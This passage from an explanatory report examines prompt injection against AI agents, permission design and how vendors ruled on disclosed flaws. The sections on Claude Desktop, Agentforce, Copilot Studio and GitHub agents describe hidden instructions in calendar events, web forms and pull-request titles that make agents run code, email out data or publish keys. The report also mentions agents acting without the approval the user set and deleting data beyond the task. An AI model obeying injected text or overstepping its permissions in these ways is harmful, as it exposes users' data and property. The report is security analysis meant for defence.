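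### Twelve approvals, sixty combinations

Suppose a user has twelve connectors. Five read private data, four bring in text that outsiders can write, and three can send data out. An attacker needs one of each, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations an attacker could use. The user approved each connector separately, and none of the twelve requests showed any of these combinations.

The combinations can also appear suddenly. This is what happens if the user installs the three senders last.

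| Approvals so far | Read private data | Bring in outside text | Send data out | Complete combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |

The first nine approvals created no dangerous combinations of this kind, but the tenth created 20. The tenth request probably looked much like the ninth. Approving it also changed what the user's agreement to the first nine connectors meant, and nobody asked the user about those again.

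The count of 60 combinations is more useful for deciding what to disconnect than for measuring risk. Removing the three senders eliminates all 60, whereas removing one of the four sources of outside text eliminates only 15. Sixty combinations are not sixty times as dangerous as one, because an attacker needs only one that works. The risk depends on how easily outsiders can write to the four sources and how freely the senders can send. For example, an attacker would find it hard to get data out through a sender that can post only to the user's own team.

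In the example, each connector does one job, but a single email connector can do all three. The inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send replies. Willison imagines an email with a request for the assistant to forward its owner's password reset messages to an outside address and then delete them. A GitHub connector had the same problem because it could read public comments from anyone, read private code, and publish text where an outsider would find it.

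If one of the five connectors that read private data is an email connector, it also brings in outside text and can send data out. With five sources of outside text and four ways to send data out, there are 100 combinations of private data, outside text and a way out. One of these needs only the email connector. The user who approved it saw a request to read and send email, which describes the access to private data and the ability to send it out quite well, but leaves out that the agent may obey anyone who writes to the inbox.

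### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta, the owner of Facebook, turned the idea into a rule for developers. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state, meaning alter something outside the conversation, or communicate externally.

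A new session starts without the earlier session's text, so an instruction hidden in that text no longer reaches the model. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check.

The form of the rule comes partly from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes its 2019 guideline that programmers should pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

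Meta applies its rule to an imaginary email assistant and gives three ways to make it safer. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft, which limits C. The landlord could similarly let one session read the repair form and send texts, and open the tenancy records only in another session that can't read the form.

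Willison likes the rule because it covers more than the trifecta, which concerns only stolen data. An injected instruction can also do harm by deleting files or buying things. But Willison objected to a diagram in which Meta marked the combination of A and C as "safe", since an agent that reads a stranger's text (A) and can change things (C) may do damage even without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test area. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". With Ayzenberg's clarification, the rule handles the objection but is harder to apply. A connector that runs programs on the landlord's computer has property C, and it also has B because the computer is a sensitive system. Someone who reads only the three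 short descriptions could easily miss that it has B.

A commentary with the same title, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), supports hard limits but raises the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. This matters if an agent keeps notes between sessions, because a hidden instruction could get into the notes while the agent is reading the public form and take effect later, when the agent has the tenancy records open.

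The rule's biggest weakness as a guide to blame is that it allows an agent to have all three properties as long as a person approves its actions. Its protection then depends on the quality of those approvals, and Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The rule is also written for developers, who choose an agent's properties deliberately, whereas someone who adds connectors one by one may create all three without knowing the rule exists. Willison, writing about OpenAI's browser agent, calls leaving such decisions to users "an unfair burden to place on almost any user".

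### Did the settings do what the user chose?

A permission is good evidence of consent only if the agent treats it as the user would expect. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, which they tried in late May and early June 2026. The agents were Claude, Claude Cowork (which works with files on the user's computer), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent).

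| Agent | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Claude | Under "Needs approval", it once created an email draft without asking. Users can't turn this behaviour off except by removing the tool. |
| Claude Cowork | Users couldn't withdraw access to a folder within the app. New sessions start without the access, but old sessions keep it if the user reopens them. |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked before every action that needed permission, and users couldn't approve in advance. |
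| ChatGPT, agent mode | Users couldn't set permissions for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking. |
| Codex | Automatic review by a model was off by default. Users could turn it on, but only for all the tools in a session. |

The Claude result matters most for consent. A user who picked "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked, but a model seems to have treated the request itself as permission. The action was minor, since a draft stays in the mailbox until somebody sends it. But in a dispute, the setting would be weak evidence that the user had approved a particular action, unless the maker also had a record of the approval prompt and the user's click.

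Michael and Roesner conclude that some of these designs create the appearance of control while reducing actual control. They couldn't inspect the companies' code, and the companies may have changed their products since. They tested the agents themselves instead of watching ordinary users, so the study is evidence of what the settings did, not of what people thought the settings did.

### What people approve

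Approval fatigue is habituation to an agent's approval prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues looked for its effects in 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could do so. Most of the reports came from GitHub, and all date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm. The rest described demonstrated attacks or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone.

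User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user had received a prompt that didn't explain what would happen. These groups total 111, so about six reports belong to both.

Even a careful reader can't tell from some permission prompts what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", a routine command that runs whatever code the file contains. A request to build a program can look just as harmless, but if one of the program's components is malicious, the build may copy the user's login keys. A user who approves either request agrees to a command without knowing its effects, much like someone who pastes a line of code from a website.

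The 290 reports are not a random sample. People are more likely to report a disaster than a prompt that worked, so nobody can calculate from these figures how often automatic approval leads to harm. Zhong and colleagues also designed a file system meant to replace many of the prompts, which gives them a reason to stress the prompts' failings. Users were seldom the only cause of the reported incidents. Failures in the software that runs the agent's tools contributed to 218 of them, and mistakes by the model to 168.

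For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

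Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to grant read-only permissions than others. This preference makes sense for a single permission, because an agent that can only read a file can't delete it, but it is a poor guide to combinations. A connector that reads private files and one that reads web pages both look read-only. Together they can complete the trifecta, because web pages bring in outside text and page requests can carry data out.

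Salerno and colleagues also argue that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference, because they may come from fatigue or a deadline. They cite a 93% approval rate for prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests may be harmless, but it means a judge can learn little from one more approval.

They found another gap between permission and intention. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which it had permission to do. These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through contacts and social media, so the percentages may not apply to practitioners in general. People outside the software industry probably find the requests harder to judge.

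### When users write the rules themselves

Letting users set rules in advance is one way to reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. Eleven were part of its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

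| How people gave permission | People | Average prompts | Actions beyond the task that were stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| They approved or refused every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules stopped unrequested actions least often. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant was working, and they usually said yes when it asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. People in all three groups reported a high level of control.

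The study put no real money or messages at risk, and some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful, so approving them wasn't always a mistake. Yan initially assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more only for the group that set rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable, but the difference from the model's review did not.

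The simulated assistant also overstepped without an attacker, but the design of the rules is relevant to combinations. Each rule covered one of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, or reading private information. None covered text from outsiders. The landlord could have written "ask before sending" but not "never send anything after reading the repair form", which would have helped most.

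### Are people who know the risks more careful?

A company might reply that users who knew about earlier incidents accepted the risk. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 124 recruited through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a paid research panel. Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. They did this most often for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools.

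Of the 147 developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who had not heard of any. The odds were about three times as high in the first group. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey, the odds ratio was 2.76, based on 183 people. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.32 to 5.78.

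Before the adjustment, 70% was only about 1.6 times 43%, so the odds ratio of 2.76 doesn't mean that 2.76 times as many people were careless. Wu and colleagues also asked all their questions at one time, so they can't tell whether the carelessness or the knowledge of incidents came first, and the result doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Developers who approve things without looking may be more likely to suffer an incident, and so to know about one. A demanding job could also explain both, if people under pressure approve faster and work in places where incidents are common. The adjustment covers how much people use agents but not their workload or the type of task.

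The answers may be inaccurate because people described their habits from memory, and someone who tends to say yes to survey questions might say yes to both. Approving without a close look can also be sensible when the action is familiar or the agent works on a copy of the files, which a developer who understands the risks may have arranged.

The result is still useful to a judge, because it does not support the assumption that someone who knows about a risk will check each request for it. Proof that a user had read about prompt injection would show that the user could have recognised the danger, but not that they thought of it when approving a calendar connector.

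### Consent to the combination

A patient who takes two medicines has agreed to each, but not to their interaction unless somebody explained it. The pharmacist has both prescriptions and can check for interactions. The program that runs an agent's connectors is in a similar position, because it has the full list of them.

The argument for holding users responsible for the combination anyway is that each permission was visible and adults can work out what they add up to. That is reasonable for an administrator who chooses connectors for a company, has time to read the documentation and is paid to think about how permissions combine. It is much weaker for the landlord, who would have to know that an agent may follow instructions written in a repair form, which even a careful reading of the three requests would not have revealed.

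What the user saw matters more than how many times they clicked.

| What the user saw | What their approval shows |
|---|---|
| A request to let one connector read or send something | They agreed to that connector's access |
| A general warning about prompt injection on a help page | Little, unless they read it and could apply it to their own connectors |
| "Always allow", or a mode that approves everything | They didn't want to be asked again, perhaps because of fatigue |
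| A request that names the data and who will receive it | They agreed to that action, if such requests are rare enough to read |
| A notice that names the connectors and what an outsider could do with them | They agreed to the combination |

For the landlord, the last kind of notice might read, "If you add texting, a stranger who fills in your repair form may be able to get your tenants' bank details." For the landlord's agreement to count as consent, the notice should appear before they add the connector, and refusing should be practical. Someone who bought an email assistant can't do much with a warning that reading and answering email is dangerous. Users should also be able to change their minds later. In Michael and Roesner's comparison, Claude Cowork users couldn't do this for an old session without leaving the app.

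In the example with twelve connectors, the program could warn once, at the tenth approval, or three times if it warned about each new way to send data out. It wouldn't need to show sixty warnings, which could be worse than none. A harder problem is recognising what each connector can do. Meta suggests having tools declare which of its three properties they involve. A program could also work this out from the connectors' descriptions.

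Yan tried something close to the second approach. A language model read the descriptions of 120 tools and sorted them by what they could do. Yan then simulated rules that used these labels to block one type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. For tools that were hard to classify, the labels sometimes changed from one run to the next. The labels are good enough for a useful warning, but Yan judges them too unreliable to act as a security boundary by themselves. They would probably be less accurate for a connector whose author wrote a misleading description, which Yan didn't test.

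None of these studies tested a warning about a combination of permissions, so it is unclear how many people would heed one. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. This is again only an association, and Wu and colleagues propose testing whether previewing an action's effects leads to better decisions.

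Consent can also go out of date through no action by the user. With MCP, an agent requests each connector's list of tools while the agent is running, so a connector that could only read messages when the user approved it may later offer a tool that sends them. A judge should therefore put the approvals and the connectors' updates in date order and find which one completed the combination of permissions. If it was an update, the user may not have approved anything that day.

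## Compare the rulings agent makers have given

Three disputes about AI agents became public on 15 April 2026. In each, at least one maker had first said that the problem was known, expected or due to the customer's settings. Salesforce then changed a default, GitHub paid for a report it had closed, and Anthropic kept its design. Together with February's calendar case and a CVE entry that lasted less than eight weeks, these are the nearest thing to precedents on agents. Comparing them requires knowing what the agent could do, who allowed it, how the maker first ruled and what changed afterwards.

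### The calendar entry and Claude Desktop

In the calendar case, the connector that could run programs was Desktop Commander. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes how researchers asked Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it". One event openly listed instructions to download and run some code, and Claude did so.

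Anthropic told LayerX that a flaw in Claude extensions "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks it commits to defending against. In Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, a spokesperson added that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and the computer's existing protections.

LayerX and Anthropic agree that no approval prompt appeared. LayerX treats the missing prompt as part of the flaw, while Anthropic treats it as a setting the user had chosen. But users did not choose everything that made the attack serious. LayerX points out that installing an extension takes one click, much like adding one to a browser. Browsers confine their extensions, but Anthropic designed Claude's to run with the user's full permissions on the computer.

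Anthropic also advised users to be as careful with connectors as with any third-party software. This helps against a dishonest connector, because a user can find out who made it. In LayerX's test, though, the connectors worked as their developers intended and the harmful instructions came from the calendar, so checking who made the connectors would not have helped.

Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX, told Infosecurity Magazine that assistants need deep access to be useful, but that their makers don't see themselves as responsible when it goes wrong. He wants a "shared responsibility" model for AI. That model might disappoint him, since the cloud version makes customers responsible for their own permissions, and an AI version could easily do the same with connectors. LayerX has a stronger case for its more specific demand, that users give explicit, informed consent at least once before calendar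 data reaches a connector that can run programs. Most users would see a single prompt.

The 10.0 rating was Paz's own, calculated with the standard scoring system. The score measures how bad an attack would be if the flaw counts as a vulnerability, so it can't settle whether the flaw is one. LayerX's report gives no CVE number, and Anthropic had decided in February not to make a change.

### Starting a connector on the user's own computer

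Some MCP connectors run on the same machine as the agent. The agent's program starts each one by running a command stored in its settings. Anyone who can change those settings can therefore make the machine run a different command, even one that doesn't start a connector.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in Anthropic's official MCP software, which many other products build on. OX asked Anthropic to let the software run only approved commands. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, that is the only word Anthropic put on record. The position often attributed to Anthropic, that developers are responsible for checking what goes into the settings, is OX's paraphrase.

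flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects similar answers from other makers. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, said that an application's author must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP did not consider the design a vulnerability. Google's team for Gemini CLI, a coding agent, called it a known issue and planned no early fix. flyingpenguin sees the similarity as a sign of shallow thinking, but it could also mean that the answer is partly right. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports the argument by ARMO, another security company, that the design is no more dangerous than ordinary commands that download and install software.

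ARMO's comparison works when developers type the command themselves, but not when a product lets somebody else supply it. At least four of the ten products in OX's list let people supply it through a web page without logging in. CVE numbers went to the products and not to the protocol, which seems right. Two of the ten products share a number, so the list is shorter than it looks. Three of the ten had patched the problem, one had added a warning, and for the other six OX recorded only that it had reported the flaw.

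The most useful comparison is between Windsurf and Cursor, two code editors with built-in agents. Hidden instructions could lead either agent to propose a change to a settings file that holds a command. According to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Windsurf made the change and ran the command without a click from the user, and the flaw received a CVE number. Cursor replied that its behaviour was by design because the user must accept the edit, but OX still considers it vulnerable. The value of that click as consent depends on whether users realised that accepting a change to a settings file could run a program.

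OX says its proposed fix would have protected millions of users at once, which is probably too optimistic. LiteLLM, one of the ten products, now allows only six common programs to start a connector, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup*. But several of those six can fetch and run other code, and OX got past a similar list in another product, Upsonic. A list would still stop the crudest attacks. OX's figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations is an estimate, and automated downloads inflate the 150 million downloads it cites.

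Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* counts login bypasses, injection bugs and escapes from a sandbox (a closed-off area for running programs) as vulnerabilities, and refers to a list of intentional behaviours that don't count. It says a malicious local connector "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the software doesn't try to protect the agent's program from it. That is a fair account of what a running connector can do, but it doesn't answer OX's main complaint, which is about who gets to choose the command that starts the connector.

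### Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio

Salesforce and Microsoft both sell platforms that businesses use to build their own agents. The security company Capsule found nearly the same problem in each, and the two makers initially responded differently.

On Salesforce's Agentforce, the agent could read enquiries from a public web form, look up customer records and send email. The business that set up the agent had given it these three abilities, which together make up the lethal trifecta. A stranger could put instructions in the form without logging in, and the agent would follow them when an employee asked it to review the enquiry. Capsule's chief executive told VentureBeat that the tests found no limit on how many records the agent would send.

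Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the leak "configuration-specific", according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Salesforce pointed to an optional setting that makes a person approve the agent's actions. Capsule objected that the default was insecure and that a person approving every operation would be "just a human clicking through the agent's actions".

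Claw Times reports that, after the press coverage, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for agents' email actions. The new default partly answers Capsule, because the agent can still read and summarise enquiries without confirmation. It also weakens Salesforce's first answer, because if the optional setting was the remedy, Salesforce was better placed than any one customer to switch it on, as Snowflake was with its second login factor.

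The confirmation covers more than Salesforce's previous repair did. In September 2025 the company Noma Security had stolen data through the same kind of form. Salesforce responded by restricting the agent to trusted web addresses and regaining control of an expired one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Capsule's attack instead sent data out by email, which that repair had left open. Repairs that deal only with the route a finder has demonstrated often have this weakness.

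Microsoft accepted Capsule's other report, about Copilot Studio, as a vulnerability. The stranger's text arrived through a SharePoint form, and the agent could read customer lists and send email through Outlook. Capsule reported this on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it 52 days later. The flaw was assigned CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5, and stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies it as command injection, a much older kind of software flaw. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, so customers had nothing to install. Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully prevent the leak, but the test it describes may have been run before the patch.

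Capsule called it highly unusual for Microsoft to give a CVE number to a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. But in 2025 Microsoft had already given one to a similar leak in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. It had also rated a leak from an agent in Copilot Studio as critical and fixed it within two months, according to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. Zenity, a security company, had built that agent itself, so Microsoft could have blamed the configuration. Microsoft's ruling suggests that a customer's choice of connectors need not decide whether the platform has a vulnerability.

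### Coding agents that leaked their own keys

The researcher Aonan Guan, with colleagues from Johns Hopkins University, attacked three agents that work on software projects hosted by GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Copilot Agent from GitHub itself, which Microsoft owns. Each agent could run commands, read text written by strangers, such as the title of a proposed change, and access secret keys, which work like passwords for other programs. Guan's text caused the agents to publish those keys.

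The projects' maintainers and Anthropic shared responsibility for the permissions. The maintainers had installed the agents and supplied some of the keys. But Anthropic's tool started Claude without restricting which commands it could run (Guan, 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*), although a tool for reviewing code has little need to run any. However, GitHub by default withholds keys from jobs triggered by an outsider's proposed change, so some projects were exposed only because their maintainers had relaxed that rule.

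All three makers paid, but their rulings differed.

- Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. It blocked the one command Guan had used, although Guan notes that another command gets the same result.
- Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the model, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The agent kept the same tools.
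- GitHub first closed the report as "informative", calling it a known issue that posed no significant risk. It later reopened the report and paid $500, describing the cause as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

Guan changed GitHub's mind by reverse-engineering its software. The code contained a filter meant to keep keys away from the agent's commands, so GitHub had evidently tried and failed to prevent this kind of theft. It is much harder for a maker to call a behaviour intended when it has built a safeguard against it.

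Anthropic said its security review tool was not designed to withstand prompt injection, and it updated the documentation to tell maintainers to use the tool only on changes they trust. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the documentation also recommends requiring approval for all outside contributors. This advice is clear and practical but hard on customers, because a security review tool is most valuable for changes from people they don't know.

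None of the three makers assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. Guan knows that some projects still use a vulnerable version, and their owners may never find out. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that automated scanners can't flag a flaw that has no CVE number. The outcome is the reverse of what one would want, because people running an old copy of a coding agent had to update it but got no CVE entry, while Copilot Studio's customers got one with nothing to install.

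Bounty payments are poor evidence of how serious a flaw is. A flaw rated critical earned $100, while a report that GitHub had once closed earned $500. A bounty does show that the maker found the report useful, but GitHub paid while still describing the problem as a limitation of its design.

### A CVE entry that did not survive

CVE-2026-35021 is a different kind of case because nobody blamed the user and no connector was involved. VulnCheck, a company authorised to assign CVE numbers, published the entry on 6 April 2026. The entry describes a flaw in the part of Claude Code that opens a text editor, where a specially written file name could make the computer run a command. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via promptEditor.ts* (2026) gives the severity as 8.4 out of 10 and lists Francesco Cipollone as the finder.

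The entry had a "disputed" tag by 13 April. VulnCheck withdrew it on 29 May, saying the faulty code "cannot be triggered through normal usage of Claude Code" (*CVE-2026-35021* (2026)). CISA had recorded that a demonstration of the attack existed. Such a demonstration can show that code would misbehave if given the wrong input, without showing that an attacker could ever deliver that input.

If VulnCheck meant that no outsider could reach the code, the withdrawal was right. "Normal usage" is an odd phrase, though, because attackers don't limit themselves to normal use. It recalls Microsoft's old definition of a vulnerability, which included a clause about using the product properly. VulnCheck also mentioned only Claude Code in its reason, although the entry had covered Anthropic's software kit for building other agents. A developer might feed that kit file names from strangers, and anyone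 judging such a case shouldn't treat the withdrawal as deciding it.

The severity score had little independent support either. *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, NIST's entry in the US national vulnerability database, gave a score from VulnCheck but none from NIST. Such gaps will be common, since NIST announced in April that it would stop fully analysing most new entries.

### What separated accepted reports from rejected ones

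| Case | Permissions and who set them | Maker's first ruling | CVE or bounty | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Read a calendar and run programs; the user installed both connectors | Outside the threat model | No CVE in LayerX's report | Nothing as of February 2026 |
| MCP local launch | Run a command from the settings; the user or a product's developer controlled them | "Expected" | Nine CVE numbers in OX's list, for products built on MCP | Some products patched; the design stayed |
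| Agentforce | Read a public form, read customer records, send email; the business connected them | Leak "configuration-specific" | No CVE at disclosure | Confirmation on by default for email |
| Copilot Studio | Read a form, read customer lists, send email; the business connected them | Accepted | CVE-2026-21520 | Microsoft patched its service |
| Claude Code Security Review | Read strangers' text, run commands, reach keys; Anthropic chose the tools and the project supplied keys | Critical | $100, no CVE | One command blocked, warning added |
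| Gemini CLI Action | Read strangers' text, use tools, reach keys; the project installed it | Accepted | $1,337, no CVE | Extra instructions to the model |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Read strangers' text, run commands, reach keys; GitHub designed the system and a developer assigned the task | Known issue, closed | $500 after reopening, no CVE | GitHub was exploring restrictions |
| CVE-2026-35021 | No permission in dispute | Not on record | CVE assigned, then withdrawn | None recorded |

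Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all accepted reports that depended on prompt injection, so its presence did not by itself lead to rejection. A high severity score did not guarantee acceptance. LayerX's report was scored 10.0 and led to no change, while Microsoft's flaw was scored 7.5 and got a patch.

The makers differed most clearly in how much of the attack's route they controlled. Microsoft and Salesforce ran the platform, the form's connection to the agent and the email action, and could change them for every customer at once. Anthropic had less control, since Claude Desktop users assemble their tools on computers it doesn't run, but it had more than its reply suggests. It distributes the extensions through its own marketplace, and its program selects which of them to use together, so it could have added the prompt that LayerX wanted.

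User approval also mattered. Cursor relied on the user's approval click, Anthropic relied on the user's choice to avoid approval prompts, and Salesforce added an approval click when it changed its default. Makers therefore treat approval both as a defence against attacks and as a reason to reject reports, even though people often approve prompts without reading them.

Rulings also depended on whether the maker had tried to prevent the harm. GitHub's filter helped Guan's report succeed, while the MCP policy disclaims protection against a malicious local connector. GitHub's published rules for finders go further and treat the user's decision to trust some content as the security boundary. Such statements are useful warnings, but they give makers a reason to promise little, because a maker that never builds a filter can't be shown to have a broken one.

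A first ruling of "intended" can also simply be wrong. Lovable, an AI tool for building websites and apps, let anyone with a free account read other users' source code and private chats with the AI, according to Intelligibberish. Triagers closed the first reports as "intentional behaviour", and the exposure continued for at least 48 days after the first report. Lovable later blamed its own documentation and then HackerOne, which hosts its bounty programme.

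These cases are a biased sample. Finders and journalists have more reason to publicise a refusal than a quick, satisfactory repair. LayerX, OX, Capsule, Noma and Zenity all sell security products or services, and OX's report on MCP also announces that its platform now detects the problem. The makers' reasons are often known only from the finders' accounts, because the makers said little in public. None of the three companies that paid Guan answered Lyons's questions.

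The sample is also too uneven for ranking companies. Anthropic appears in four of the five cases, partly because it created MCP and makes a widely used coding agent. OpenAI also sells agents but appears in none. It may have had fewer such disputes, or the same number in private.

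## Judge three agent cases by the same questions

In most public disputes about agents, outsiders don't know which settings were on by default or what the user saw before approving them. The three cases below are invented, so we can fix those facts and then change them one at a time.

A dental practice buys an AI assistant for its email. From the first login, the assistant can read the inbox, open the patient files and send messages without asking. A stranger writes to ask about a check-up and adds an instruction in white text on a white background. The assistant follows it and emails the patient list to the stranger.

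A woman who sells second-hand furniture online uses a general assistant app. In March she adds a connector that reads and answers messages on the marketplace where she sells. In May she adds one from the maker of her electronic door lock, so that she can let the cleaner in while she is at work. She ticks "Always allow" both times. A supposed buyer sends a message instructing the assistant to open her front door. The assistant does so, and a thief takes her bicycle.

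An engineer at a delivery company starts a coding agent in a mode that skips all approvals, on a laptop that holds the password to the company's live database. She asks the agent to clear out old test data. It also deletes a week of real orders, with no outsider involved.

| Question | Dental practice | Front door | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the definition of a vulnerability cover it? | Probably, under the CVE rules | Not for the connectors; arguably for the app | No |
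| Could the user see what the step would do? | There was no step | She saw each permission, but not what they did together | Yes |
| Would ordinary care have been enough? | No | Only if she had gone without a connector | Yes, and she needed it only once |
| Would a safer default have helped at a bearable cost? | Yes | Yes | She had one and switched it off |
| Who chose the setting? | The maker | She chose the parts; the app's maker chose how they interact | The engineer, and her employer left the mode available |
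| Who bears the loss? | The practice, unless its contract helps | She or her insurer, unless a court finds a defect | Her employer |

### The dental practice

Under the CVE rules, a CNA should call this default a vulnerability, because the setting came with the product, the outsider needed only an email address, and few dentists would expect a stranger's email to be able to send out their files. The maker could answer that the risk was well documented and widely known, but people who run dental practices would have to know about it, not only security researchers.

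Under Microsoft's definition, whether this is a vulnerability depends on how one describes the weakness. The maker deliberately let the assistant send email on its own, and the definition excludes deliberate choices. But the maker presumably didn't intend to let strangers give the assistant orders. Microsoft seems to have taken the second view of its own product when it accepted the Copilot Studio report.

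The staff could not have prevented the theft by reading more carefully. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), a team at IBM hid instructions in a bug report so that people saw only blank space while the agent read the full text. Similarly, a receptionist who opened the stranger's email would have seen only a question about a check-up.

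The maker should make a simple change to the design. The assistant could ask before it sends anything from the patient files to an address the practice has never written to. Practices seldom need to send patient information to a new address, so the prompt would be rare enough for people to read.

The maker might dispute who chose the setting. Suppose the office manager went through a set-up page with a box marked "Send without asking". If the box was already ticked, the maker still chose the setting. If she ticked it herself and the manual explained it, the CVE rule on changes by an authorised user weighs against calling this a vulnerability. Old copies of the set-up page would show whether the box was ticked by default. Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that when agents cause harm, courts should be able to hold missing records against the company that controlled them.

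The practice is in a weak position to recover its loss. The European directive doesn't help, because the practice is a business and its loss is a leak. It must rely on its contract, which may cap the maker's liability at, say, a year's fees, and it may have to answer to its patients meanwhile. The maker is the cheapest cost avoider and ought to pay, but even with the clearest design fault, the customer may be left with most of the loss.

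### The front door

Both connectors worked as their makers intended, so neither has a vulnerability. The app is harder to classify. It let a stranger's message open a lock, which breaks a rule any householder would take for granted. The CVE definition covers breaches of an implicit policy like this one. But the user ticked both boxes, and a CNA should not count an authorised user's documented changes as a vulnerability.

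This case depends on what the app's documentation explained. If it described each setting separately, nobody had documented the combination she created. If it clearly explained that a message read through one connector can trigger another, the maker has the better argument. A CNA that still can't decide should assign a CVE number.

Dates could also change the verdict. If the lock's connector could open the door only after an update in June, she never approved the action the thief used.

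Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, explain why such cases are hard to assign: each part can pass its own safety review, and "no party manufactures an agentic composition". They propose to measure each party's contribution as

P(harm, as things happened) − P(harm, without that party's decisions)

and to count it only if a reasonably informed party in that role could have foreseen the harm. Without the marketplace connector, the lock connector, the app or the user's approvals, the door would have stayed shut. All four parties therefore contributed equally, and the result depends entirely on foresight. The app's maker could foresee the harm, because prompt injection is public knowledge. The lock's maker could foresee that an assistant might open a door by mistake. A furniture seller could hardly be expected to foresee either.

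That would divide responsibility equally between the app's maker and the lock's maker. The formula leaves out how easily each could have prevented the harm, but here both had an easy fix, so both should change their designs. The app could ask the user before using the lock in any session that has read marketplace messages. The lock's maker could require the app to ask every time. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic says a connector's author can mark a tool so that it always asks, even if the user has told the program to allow it.

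The user bears the loss at first. Her home insurer may ask for signs of forced entry, and there are none. If she lives in the European Union and the app came onto the market after 8 December 2026, she could argue that it was defective. A court would then have to decide whether "damage to property" includes a stolen bicycle, and whether ticking "Always allow" for a front door was a fault that should reduce her compensation.

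### The engineer and the live database

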